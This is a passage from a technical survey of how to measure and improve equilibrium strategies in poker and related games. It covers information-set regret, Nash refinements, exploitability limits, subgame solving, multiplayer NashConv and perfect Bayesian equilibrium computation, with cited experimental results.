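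In no-limit hold'em, a program cannot visit every information set, so it can only take the maximum over a sample. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, and it is weak if serious mistakes are rare. If one set in a million contains such a mistake, a random sample of 100,000 sets has about a 90 per cent chance of missing them all. Sampling sets by playing games is worse, because it favours sets that are reached often. The estimated regret at each sampled set may also be too low. In the last betting round the program can often compute the regret exactly, but earlier in the hand it would need an attacker such as local best response, which has the weaknesses already described.

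A sample is better suited to estimating other summaries of regret, such as the average over information sets. That estimate is unbiased if the regret at each sampled set is exact. A sample can also put an upper bound on how common large regrets are. For example, if 3,000 randomly chosen sets all have a regret below one big blind, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one set in a thousand has a regret above that level.

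Neither Johanson and colleagues nor Bowling and colleagues report a maximum information-set regret for limit hold'em, and Lisý and Bowling report none for no-limit hold'em. It is unclear whether anyone else has measured it in a full-size game. The largest game in which Ren and colleagues measured it was Liar's Dice with six faces, and limit hold'em has about 13 billion times as many information sets.

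## Evidence from play: does low regret everywhere earn more against opponents who err?

Every Nash strategy earns the value of the game against an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy, so low regret at rarely reached information sets can earn more only when the opponent makes mistakes. In experiments on small games, equilibrium strategies chosen to play sensibly after a mistake earned more than an ordinary Nash strategy from a solver. But requiring only that the strategy avoid dominated choices gave most of that benefit.

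### Gifts that a strategy hands back

As noted earlier, a Nash strategy may give back the profit from an opponent's mistake. How much this costs depends on how often the mistake happens. Suppose that two strategies for player $i$, $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_i'$, differ only at the information set $I$ and at the player's later decisions. Against the opponent's actual strategy $\tau$,

$$u_i(\sigma_i',\tau)-u_i(\sigma_i,\tau)=\pi^{(\sigma_i,\tau)}(I)\,d(I),$$

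where $d(I)$ is the difference in expected payoff once play has reached $I$. Take the example that Miltersen and Sørensen quote, in which a player is sure of winning 1 dollar and the opponent then offers 10,000 dollars by mistake. If this happens once in 10,000 games, a strategy that ignores the offer wins 1 dollar per game and one that accepts it wins almost 2. A rare mistake can thus be worth as much as everything else in the game.

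The difference $d(I)$ depends on the opponent's actual mistakes, whereas information-set regret depends on the opponent's strategy in the solver's profile, so the two can differ even at an information set that equilibrium play reaches regularly. *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006) gives an example based on three-card poker, in which a player who faces a bet may raise it by one dollar, and the other player must then call or fold. A standard linear-programming solver returned an equilibrium in which player 1 passes with the highest card, player 2 bluffs with the lowest card a third of the time, and player 1 then calls instead of raising.

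Player 1 cannot lose this hand. Calling wins 2 dollars, while raising wins 2 if player 2 folds and 3 if player 2 calls. In equilibrium player 2 always folds the lowest card to a raise, so player 1 has no regret for calling, and both exploitability and maximum information-set regret are zero. But if player 2 mistakenly calls the raise with probability $m$, raising earns $m$ dollars more on average each time this situation arises, which is once in 18 hands. Information-set regret detects when a player fails to profit from mistakes the opponent has already made, but it can miss when a player gives the opponent no chance to make a later one. Here, the rule against dominated strategies excludes calling, because raising never wins less and sometimes wins more.

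### Refined strategies against imperfect opponents

Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014), in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, measured what these differences are worth. They compared four kinds of equilibrium strategy:

| Strategy | Requirement beyond Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Unrefined | None: whatever the linear program returns |
| Undominated | Uses no dominated strategy |
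| Quasi-perfect | Allows for the opponent's past and future mistakes |
| Normal-form proper | The same, and assumes that costlier mistakes are much rarer |

The last two differ in a game called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Player 2 hides a penny showing heads or tails, and player 1 wins one unit by guessing correctly. Before the guess, player 2 may also give player 1 a gift of one unit, which is always a mistake. If player 2 is equally likely to make this mistake with heads and with tails, both guesses are equally good after a gift, so a quasi-perfect strategy may always guess heads. Against an opponent who gives the gift only with tails, that strategy earns 1 unit in total when it receives a gift, while guessing at random, as a normal-form proper strategy must, earns 1.5 on average.

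All four strategies guarantee the value of the game, so exploitability cannot distinguish them. Čermák and colleagues instead calculated each one's expected payoff against three types of imperfect opponent. The first used CFR, stopped before it had converged. The second used Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action from simulated games and is not guaranteed to converge in games with hidden information. The third followed quantal response, a model of human error in which a player chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u(a)}$, where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff. At $\lambda=0$ the player acts at random. At $\lambda=1$, a player with two options chooses the worse one about 27 per cent of the time if its expected payoff is one unit lower, and less than 1 per cent of the time if it is five units lower.

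To put the payoffs in context, they also found the best and worst that any Nash strategy could do against each opponent $\tau$. For the best, they solved

$$\max_{\sigma_1}u_1(\sigma_1,\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\min_{\sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v,$$

and for the worst they minimized the same payoff. Their undominated strategy is the solution of this problem when $\tau$ acts uniformly at random.

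The experiments used Leduc poker with one-chip bets, four-card Goofspiel in which players learn only who won each round, and randomly generated games. In Leduc, all three refinements beat the unrefined strategy against every type of opponent and came close to the best possible Nash strategy. The three differed by at most 0.00006 chips per game against CFR, 0.008 against tree search and 0.03 against quantal response. The 0.03 gap arose because the undominated strategy did especially well against nearly random opponents, the kind it is optimized for.

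The benefit also depended heavily on how badly the opponent played. In Leduc, the plotted payoffs against CFR varied by only a few thousandths of a chip, from roughly −0.084 to −0.080, while those against the other two types of opponent varied by tenths of a chip. A developer who expects strong opponents therefore has little to gain from any refinement in this game.

In the random games, the best and worst Nash strategies earned exactly the same when neither player could observe the other's actions, because a player who cannot see the opponent's moves cannot react to a mistake. In Goofspiel, the refinements fell slightly further short of the best Nash strategy against tree search, which mixed the right plans in the wrong proportions. None of the refinements account for this kind of error.

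Čermák and colleagues concluded that no new refinement is likely to do dramatically better, and that undominated strategies are good enough for many applications. Quasi-perfect strategies, unlike undominated ones, are guaranteed to have zero regret at every information set, given suitable beliefs. The two kinds of strategy performed similarly, which suggests that in these games low regret everywhere adds little to the payoff of a strategy that already avoids dominated choices.

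Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, object that low regret everywhere does not in general earn more against opponents who err. They note that few strategies in poker are dominated, since the opponent can usually make a later mistake that would justify an odd choice. The version of Guess-the-Ace with a second gift is a game where low regret everywhere does not earn more. However, their footnote describes the 2014 evidence as two small poker games and two models of error, which leaves out Goofspiel, the random games and one type of opponent.

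### Exact refinements in larger games

Farina and colleagues did not play any matches. They measured how long their method took to compute exact refinements, and how small the forced probabilities had to be. The method solves the game with a fairly large perturbation, checks whether the form of the solution would stay optimal as the perturbation shrinks to zero, and halves the perturbation if not. These are the total times:

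| Game | Nash | Quasi-perfect | EFPE | Final perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 0.4 s | 7 s | 1 min | 1/2,560 |
| Leduc poker, 9 ranks | 4.9 s | 52 s | 23 min | 1/81,920 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 1 min | 3.4 min | 2.5 min | 1/80 |

Older methods had not finished the last two games after six hours. One of these methods needed a perturbation of about $10^{-5883}$ for a quasi-perfect equilibrium of five-rank Leduc.

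In five-rank Leduc, perturbed CFR+ and EGT may have been approaching an equilibrium that differs from any EFPE in some of its choices. The solution that the program found at a perturbation of 1/1,280 did not extend to the limit as the perturbation went to zero, and the forced probabilities that worked best for these two solvers, 0.005 and 0.01, are at least six times larger.

Farina and Sandholm (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, tested refined strategies in play. They assumed that a computer program never errs in carrying out its strategy, so they modeled trembles, or small chances of error, only for its opponent. The resulting one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium is easier to compute because the perturbation appears only in the linear program's objective, not its constraints. For player 1 in Liar's Dice, computing it took 27 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 18 seconds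 for an ordinary quasi-perfect equilibrium and 11 minutes for an EFPE. In a simplified endgame from the Libratus match, with 21.6 million leaves, it took about 20 minutes for player 1, and the programs for the other two refinements failed.

The opponents were the successive strategies from a 10,000-iteration run of CFR. Against them, the refined strategy usually had a higher expected payoff than Nash strategies from two commercial linear-programming solvers, Gurobi and CPLEX. Its advantage was sometimes several times the value of the game in the poker endgame, but only around 1 per cent of the value in Goofspiel. Expressing the advantage relative to the game's value can exaggerate the benefit when that value is close to zero. In Kuhn poker, for example, an advantage equal to the value would be just 1/18 of a unit per hand.

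In Liar's Dice, however, a commercial solver's strategy sometimes earned more than the refined one until the opponent's exploitability exceeded about three times the value of the game. An ordinary solver can return a sensible equilibrium by chance. CPLEX's strategies for the poker endgame were numerically flawed, so that comparison is unreliable. Farina and Sandholm call the experiment a "smoke test" and warn against treating it as proof of an advantage over human opponents.

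### The case for stopping at exploitability

A strategy with low exploitability is safe against every opponent, including those who make mistakes. Cepheus cannot lose more than about one thousandth of a big blind per game beyond the game's value, on average over the two seats, whichever information sets its opponent steers towards. If it would make a bad decision somewhere, its exploitability already includes the damage, weighted by how often a perfect opponent could bring that decision about. Against opponents who make mistakes, the strategy may still miss extra profit.

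Maximum information-set regret can also count errors that never reduce a program's winnings. In the Kuhn equilibrium where player 1 always bets the king, folding it after a pass has a regret of 3, but a program that follows its strategy exactly will never face that decision, whatever mistakes player 2 makes. One-sided refinement ignores such decisions, and a developer could likewise take the maximum regret only over information sets that the program's own strategy allows play to reach. However, a solver's approximate output contains few probabilities of exactly zero, so this would exclude few sets unless the developer also set a minimum reach probability.

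Perturbations increase exploitability or computing time, and they also build in assumptions about which mistakes are likely. The Christmas game shows that forcing actions to be played with equal probabilities can leave a strategy vulnerable to an opponent whose mistakes depend on their hidden information, as human mistakes often do.

However, effort spent on unreached information sets can be useful even if exploitability is all that matters. Strong poker programs use subgame solving. They start with a rough strategy for the whole game and recompute the part that play has reached. To do this safely, the program solves an auxiliary game in which the opponent can decline to enter this part and take the payoff that the rough strategy would have conceded. If the opponent always declines, play in the auxiliary game never reaches the decisions that the program has to make, and almost any play at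 those decisions may be part of an equilibrium.

Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, but can also forfeit and lose 1. The rough strategy forfeits half the time and otherwise guesses heads. Here it is with two other strategies that are also equilibria of the auxiliary game:

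| Player 1's strategy | Guaranteed payoff | One-sided loss in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the solver forces player 2 to enter sometimes, and equally often with heads and tails, forfeiting lowers player 1's expected payoff. Player 1 then always guesses, which limits the loss to 0.5. In experiments on several standard games, Kubíček and colleagues found that refinement could cut the overall strategy's exploitability by more than half. They needed to force only the decisions to enter, which added little computation. Refinement helps because decisions unreachable in the auxiliary game are often reachable in the real one.

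### Scoring a strategy against likely opponents

Exploitability assumes an opponent who finds the perfect reply, and maximum regret gives every information set equal importance. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, propose measuring how well a strategy does against opponents who try to exploit it with limited skill. A response function $f$ describes how such an opponent replies to each strategy, and the score is the payoff that results:

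$$v_f(\sigma_1)=u_1\big(\sigma_1,f(\sigma_1)\big).$$

If $f$ is a best response, the score is the payoff that $\sigma_1$ guarantees, so it ranks strategies in the same order as their one-sided loss. With a weaker $f$, the score can differ between strategies that are equally exploitable but not equally easy to exploit. Suppose one strategy loses a unit whenever the opponent opens with a certain action, and another loses a unit only if the opponent makes ten particular two-way choices in a row. Both have the same worst case, but an opponent who tries plans at random would almost certainly find the first weakness within 100 attempts and would have only about a 9 per cent chance of finding the second.

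Davis and colleagues cite a tournament among Leduc strategies in which the correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when strategies were ranked by total winnings, and 0.30 when the weakest strategy was eliminated in each round.

They also adapted CFR to find strategies with high scores. One player learns as usual, while in each iteration the other plays $f$'s reply to the learner's current strategy. The score of the learner's average strategy provably converges to the best possible score if $f$ is a "pretty-good response", meaning that the opponent never does better by replying to a wrong guess about the learner's strategy. In that case, the score is also the least that player 1 can expect against an opponent who uses $f$ with imperfect information about player 1's strategy.

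In their Leduc experiment, the opponent used UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, with a limited number of samples. UCT is not guaranteed to be a pretty-good response, but the method still worked. A strategy trained against UCT with a given number of samples earned more than a near-equilibrium strategy did against UCT with that many samples or fewer. The trained strategy was highly exploitable, but it lost only slightly to the near-equilibrium strategy in direct play. UCT opponents with many more samples did exploit it. How informative the score is therefore depends on the choice of opponents, and Davis and colleagues recommend using several response functions of varying strength.

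### Exploitability as a spending limit

A program can also deviate from equilibrium to exploit a particular opponent, using exploitability to limit the risk. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, call a strategy $\varepsilon$-safe if its exploitability, in the sense of one-sided loss, is at most $\varepsilon$. They define its gain as its payoff against the expected opponent minus the value of the game. A standard method, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows a known model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays a perfect reply. This is the same as maximizing

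$$p\times\text{gain}-(1-p)\times\text{one-sided loss}.$$

For example, suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The best strategy changes with $p$ as follows:

| Confidence in the model, $p$ | Strategy | Gain | One-sided loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | All three equally | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
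| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

The middle strategy achieves two thirds of the possible gain with one third of the risk. The trade-off can be better in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that, against one opponent in Leduc poker, a response with $p=0.5$ gained 46 per cent as much as the best response and was 6 per cent as exploitable.

In large games, a program can only look a few moves ahead, and earlier methods assumed that the opponent would play perfectly after that. Milec and colleagues use their model of the opponent for that later play too. Against one Leduc opponent, which never bets in the first round and never folds in the second, their method won 2.3 per game when set to full confidence in the model, compared with 1 for the earlier method. But their method considered only two ways of continuing beyond its search, so it could not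 produce an unexploitable strategy even at its most cautious setting.

Li and Huang address the risk that the model is wrong. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and records how often the opponent takes each action in different situations. When the evidence shows a clear departure from equilibrium, the program computes several restricted responses. Before using one, it calculates how much that exact strategy would lose to a full best response, and rejects the strategy if the loss exceeds a fixed limit. An error in the model can therefore reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss past the limit, apart from any error in the computed value of the game.

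In Leduc, the program's strategies had an exploitability of at most 0.15 chips per hand. A program that used the same model but simply mixed the equilibrium strategy with a best response reached 2.04, over 13 times that limit. The check requires an exact best response, so the method works only in games small enough to compute one.

The amount a player can risk on exploiting an opponent can also grow during a match. Farina describes a method that adds up the profit from the opponent's mistakes and lets the player risk it on further exploitation. An equilibrium strategy that gives this profit back would leave the player less to risk.

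### What a match result can establish

A clear loss shows that a strategy is exploitable, but a draw shows very little about how close it is to equilibrium, even if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents. The program learned to exploit weak opponents, including ones unlike those it trained against, without doing worse against equilibrium opponents. This is good evidence that the program can adapt, but it doesn't put an upper limit on how exploitable the program is.

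Large winnings from weak opponents do not indicate low regret, since a strategy can specialize in exploiting one common mistake and play badly elsewhere. Even when lower regret does earn more, a match may be too short to show it. Suppose a correction wins an extra five big blinds in a situation that arises once in a thousand hands of limit hold'em. The average improvement is 0.005 big blinds per hand. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, it would take about 3.8 million hands for the improvement to exceed the usual 95 per cent margin of error.

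In small games, researchers can remove the effect of luck by calculating expected payoffs exactly, as Čermák and colleagues and Farina and Sandholm did. But both studies compared exact equilibria, and neither reported maximum information-set regret. In Leduc, ordinary and perturbed CFR+ produce approximate strategies whose maximum regrets differ by a factor of about a hundred. A more direct test would calculate what each of these strategies earns against the same range of imperfect opponents.

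## More than two players, and payoffs that are not zero-sum

The guarantees described so far depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, NashConv still measures how much players could gain by deviating. But a player who follows an exact equilibrium strategy may lose heavily when the others change theirs. An irrational plan at a decision that play never reaches can also determine everyone's payoff.

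### What NashConv still measures

Computing NashConv takes one best-response walk per player, which treats all the other players' moves as chance events. NashConv is still zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the payoffs do not always add up to the same number, the program must also compute each player's current payoff and subtract it from that player's best-response payoff.

What disappears is the link between one player's possible gain and another's possible loss. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, define a player's vulnerability as the most their payoff can fall when the other players change strategy:

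$$\text{Vul}_i(\sigma)=u_i(\sigma)-\min_{\sigma_{-i}'}u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}').$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, lowering player 1's payoff is the same as raising player 2's. Player 1's vulnerability is therefore player 2's deviation gain, and the two vulnerabilities add up to NashConv. This may not hold in games with more players or with payoffs that are not zero-sum.

Their game Offense-Defense has three players. Player 0 relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 wins one unit from player 0 unless player 0 defends. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 1 wins one unit from player 2, and the same applies with the roles reversed. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, neither wins anything.

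| Player 0 | Player 1 attacks | Player 2 attacks | Payoffs to 0, 1, 2 | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relaxes | player 2 | player 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| relaxes | player 0 | player 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| relaxes | player 0 | player 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 2 |
| defends | player 2 | player 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

When players 1 and 2 attack each other, the profile is an equilibrium whether player 0 relaxes or defends, so NashConv is 0 in both cases. But player 0's vulnerability is 2 when relaxing and 0 when defending. Player 1 can start harming player 0 without changing its own payoff, because by attacking player 0 it wins one unit and loses one to player 2. In a two-player zero-sum game, a change that leaves one player's payoff the same cannot lower the other's.

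Vulnerability is hard to compute in card games because the opponents have to coordinate without seeing one another's cards. A program therefore cannot treat them as a single player with perfect recall, so the usual best-response walk does not apply.

Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players each get one unit if they choose the same action, $a$ or $b$, and nothing otherwise. It is an equilibrium for both to choose $a$ or for both to choose $b$. If one training run ends in the first equilibrium and another ends in the second, each has a NashConv of zero. But if a player from the first run plays one from the second, both get nothing and NashConv is 2.

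With more players, it also matters more whether a report gives the sum of the deviation gains or the largest gain. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, prefer the largest, because the sum can stay the same while one player's gain doubles. They use the largest gain to check subgame solving in poker with three to six players, where the two-player safety guarantee no longer holds. After re-solving a subgame for one player, their program computes an upper bound on how much the largest gain has risen, and keeps the old strategy if the bound exceeds 0.02 antes.

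Without this check, a standard re-solving method raised the largest gain by more than 0.02 in 29 per cent of its updates in three-player Kuhn poker and 2 per cent in three-player Leduc. The check rejected every such update, and accepted 41 per cent of all the method's updates in Kuhn and 86 per cent in Leduc. In six-player Kuhn poker, the re-solve took 170 minutes and the check about 27 seconds. The check covers only one deviating player at a time, so it does not limit what player 0 in Offense-Defense could lose when both opponents change their strategies.

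### Low regret without equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average regrets over a run add up to the NashConv of the average profile. The proof of this equality fails for other games. If the game is not zero-sum, the players' payoffs during the run no longer cancel. With three or more players, averaging each opponent's strategy separately loses any correlation between the opponents' moves.

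Suppose, for example, that the coordination game is changed so that both players get 2 when they both choose $a$ and 1 when they both choose $b$, and that they alternate between these two outcomes. Each earns 1.5 per round on average. Always choosing $a$ would have earned 1, so each player's average regret is −0.5. But each player's average strategy chooses $a$ half the time, and if both play it independently, each earns 0.75. Either could gain 0.25 by always choosing $a$, so the average profile has a NashConv of 0.5 even though both players had negative regret.

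In this game, CFR would choose $a$ in every round after its random first one, rather than alternate. But in general, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over joint plans under which no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before learning which plan was drawn. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, proved that regret minimization also eliminates strictly dominated strategies, including those that become dominated once others are removed. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that this helps little in full Texas hold'em, where very few actions are dominated.

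In experiments, CFR has done better than this theory guarantees. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) cites a CFR profile for three-player Kuhn poker in which no player could gain more than 0.0045. In three-player Leduc, a 2010 experiment produced a profile in which a player could still gain 0.130, and *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020) concluded that CFR does not converge there. MacQueen and Wright later reduced the gain to at most 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+, so the game itself did not cause the earlier failure.

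They suggest an explanation. Some multiplayer games are the sum of separate two-player games, one for each pair of players, with a constant total payoff. In these games, the average strategies of regret-minimizing players do converge to equilibrium. Offense-Defense is such a game, so this is not enough to limit a player's vulnerability. The strategies of each pair must also be close to equilibrium in that pair's own game. If no player could gain more than $\gamma$ in any of the paired games, and those games together reproduce the real payoffs to within $\delta$, then with $n$ players

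$$\text{Vul}_i\le(n-1)\gamma+2\delta.$$

In Offense-Defense, player 1 could gain one unit in the game against player 0 alone, so $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=0$. The bound is 2, which is exactly what player 0 can lose. For the strategies that CFR+ learned in three-player Leduc, $\gamma$ averaged 0.004 and $\delta$ averaged 0.009, which gives a bound of 0.026. The bounds were about 2.5 times as large as the losses when players from different training runs played each other. These figures apply only to opponents who also trained with CFR+, and an opponent who plays differently could cause larger losses.

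### Minimizing the players' gains directly

Since CFR has no guarantee here, Ganzfried minimizes the gains themselves. The method, projected exploitability descent (PED), reduces NashConv, although Ganzfried's main measure of success is the largest deviation gain. The program writes each player's strategy $x_i$ as the probabilities of that player's own sequences of actions. Each iteration has four steps:

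1. Find a best response $b_j$ for every player $j$ by linear programming.
2. Hold these best responses fixed and compute how NashConv changes with each player's strategy, $g_i=\sum_j\nabla_{x_i}\big[u_j(b_j,x_{-j})-u_j(x)\big]$.
3. Move each strategy a small step in the direction $-g_i$.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid strategy.

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv is a convex function of these probabilities, so descending it leads to an equilibrium. In other games, it can have local minima that are not equilibria, and PED is not guaranteed to avoid them.

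Ganzfried compared PED with ordinary CFR and fictitious play on three-player Kuhn poker with five and six cards. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the others' average strategies. All three methods started from uniform strategies and ran for 20,000 iterations. Exact methods can solve the usual four-card version in seconds, but an improved exact solver had not solved the five-card version after eight hours.

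With five cards, CFR did very well for several hundred iterations and then became much worse. Fictitious play reached about the same largest gain as PED, but fluctuated more and had a higher NashConv. PED improved slowly and almost without interruption. With six cards, both older methods beat PED throughout, and fictitious play beat CFR. The best results came from a hybrid that ran fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, then used PED to improve the best profile from that run. This reduced both the largest gain and NashConv to well below $10^{-4}$.

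PED may be steady partly because its step size shrinks by 5 per cent every 200 iterations, ending at 0.6 per cent of its starting value. A program whose steps keep shrinking will settle down whether or not it is near an equilibrium. The comparison also left out CFR+, which had done slightly better than CFR in three-player Leduc. Still, the comparison shows that a user of CFR in a multiplayer game should measure the gains throughout the run and keep the best profile, because the last average may be much worse.

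### A threat that decides the outcome

A solver that reaches zero NashConv may still have found an equilibrium that depends on an irrational plan. Kroer and colleagues give a two-player example with payoffs that are not zero-sum. Player 1 can stop or continue. Stopping pays 1 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. If player 1 continues, player 2 can accept, which pays 5 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or punish, which pays both players 0.

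If player 2 plans to punish, player 1 does best to stop. Player 2 then gets 5 and has no reason to change the plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because if player 1 continued, player 2 would lose one unit by punishing instead of accepting. If player 2 plans to accept, player 1 continues, which raises player 1's payoff from 1 to 5 and lowers player 2's from 5 to 1.

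In the similar zero-sum game earlier, player 2's bad plan did not affect the equilibrium outcome, because player 1 ended the game whatever player 2 planned to do. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so an irrational plan within an equilibrium can only fail to take advantage of an opponent's mistake. In the present game, the irrational plan determines who gets 5 units.

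Correcting the irrational plan can also make NashConv much worse:

| Player 1 stops | Player 2 | NashConv | Maximum information-set regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% of the time | always punishes | 0.002 | 1 |
| 99.9% of the time | always accepts | 3.996 | 3.996 |
| never | always accepts | 0 | 0 |

A solver that switched one player's strategy at a time would have to pass through a much worse profile to get from the first profile in the table to the sensible equilibrium. NashConv would rise from 0.002 to about 4 if player 2 switched first, or to 2 if player 1 did.

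A method that follows NashConv downhill can even be drawn towards the threat. Let $q$ be the probability that player 1 continues and $p$ the probability that player 2 punishes. Then

$$\text{NashConv}=\begin{cases}(1-q)(4-5p)+pq & \text{if } p\le\frac45,\\ q(6p-4) & \text{if } p\ge\frac45.\end{cases}$$

If both probabilities start at one half, steepest descent raises $p$ twice as fast as $q$, because a stronger threat reduces what player 1 could gain by continuing. Once $p$ passes 2/3, $q$ starts to fall. With small steps, PED would end near $p=\frac45$ and $q=0$, where player 1 always stops and NashConv is zero. CFR would find the sensible equilibrium from the same starting point. In its first round, continuing earns player 1 an average of 2.5 units, compared with 1 for stopping, and accepting is better for player 2, so player 1 continues and player 2 accepts from the second round on.

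Maximum information-set regret detects the threat. If player 1 always stops, player 2's regret is $p$ and player 1's is the larger of $4-5p$ and zero. At least one of these regrets is 2/3 or more for every $p$. A maximum regret below 2/3 therefore rules out any profile in which player 1 always stops, but a NashConv of zero does not.

### Regret from stated beliefs

Player 2 knows the exact position after player 1 continues, but when an unreached information set contains several positions, its regret depends on the player's beliefs about which one they are in. In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Christine Konicki, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman compute a solution that includes both a profile and beliefs about the positions in every information set. The believed regret at an information set is its one-step regret, calculated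 with these beliefs instead of reach probabilities.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium, as Giacomo Bonanno defined it in 2011, is a strategy profile with beliefs under which no player has any regret. The beliefs must follow Bayes' rule at every point play can reach and be consistent with a ranking of all positions by plausibility.

In this ranking, a chance event or an action that the profile uses leaves a position as plausible as before, while an action that the profile never uses makes it less plausible. At each information set, the player must give positive probability to the most plausible positions and none to the rest. For example, suppose player 1 never gives player 2 the move, and player 2 would always choose $d$ over $e$. If player 3 has to move without knowing whether player 2 chose $d$ or $e$, player 3 must believe it was $d$, because $e$ would require a second departure from the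 profile.

This condition is easier to check than the limit condition of Kreps and Wilson, but it is weaker. Suppose chance selects one of two outcomes with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and neither player sees it. Player 1 then takes an action that the profile never uses. Since player 1 did not know the outcome either, the action gives no evidence about it. Player 2 should therefore still assign the outcomes probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but the plausibility ranking alone does not require this.

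### The PBE-CFR algorithm

Konicki and colleagues adapted CFR to reduce believed regret. PBE-CFR starts with uniform strategies and beliefs, then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the value of each action at every information set under the current beliefs, and add the resulting regrets to the stored totals.
2. Choose new action probabilities in proportion to the positive totals, as in CFR.
3. Recompute the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at information sets that play can reach and an even split among the most plausible positions elsewhere.

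At the end, the program averages the strategies at each information set, weighting every iteration equally, and computes beliefs for the average profile. PBE-CFR does not weight its regrets by reach probability, so it does not learn slowly, as CFR does, at sets that the opponent avoids. In the example with the two chance outcomes, PBE-CFR's even split would give beliefs of one half each. But if the average includes the uniform first iteration, every action keeps some probability, so Bayes' rule determines all the final beliefs.

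For two-player zero-sum games, Konicki and colleagues state that after $T$ iterations the believed regret at an information set with $|A|$ actions is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_i|A|}{\sqrt T},$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the range of the player's payoffs. Unlike the bound that follows from CFR's guarantee, this one does not grow as the reach probability falls.

However, the proof has a gap. It shows that regret averaged over the iterations is small, but not that the average profile's regret is no larger, which is treated as true by definition. Kuhn poker is a counterexample. Suppose player 1 always bets the king and bets the jack in every other iteration, while player 2 always folds the queen to a bet. In iterations where player 1 bets the jack, the two cards are equally likely after a bet, and calling would be one unit better than folding. In the other iterations, the card must be the king, and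 calling would be one unit worse. Player 2's regret therefore averages zero. But player 1's average strategy bets the jack half the time, so the card is the king with probability 2/3, and calling would be 1/3 of a unit better than folding.

CFR's weights prevent this error. A bet is twice as likely in the iterations with a bluff, so CFR counts those iterations twice as much, and player 2 learns to call. These weights slow learning at information sets that players avoid, but they also make the averages correct. PBE-CFR may still converge in practice, but the published argument does not prove that it does.

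### Measured regret and running time

Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on two-player games whose payoffs are not zero-sum, where it has no guarantee. In each round, chance selects an outcome that neither player sees, player 1 acts, and player 2 sees that action and replies. Each player then receives a random reward of up to 10 units. The researchers used simplified models of these games, about 1,200 with three rounds and 800 with four, and recorded the largest believed regret in each. These are the averages:

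| Iterations | Three rounds | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These regrets are tiny compared with the payoffs, but they had almost stopped falling. Ten times as many iterations reduced them by only 30 and 15 per cent, whereas a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ would have reduced them by 68 per cent. The games are also an easy test of beliefs, because the players share the same uncertainty about the current chance outcome. Unlike poker players, they do not have to infer an opponent's private information from the opponent's actions.

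PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR for the same number of iterations, but the times were of the same order of magnitude. Ranking the positions adds work that can grow with the square of the number of actions. Konicki and colleagues did not report the regret of ordinary CFR at individual information sets, so the experiment does not show how much lower that regret is with PBE-CFR.

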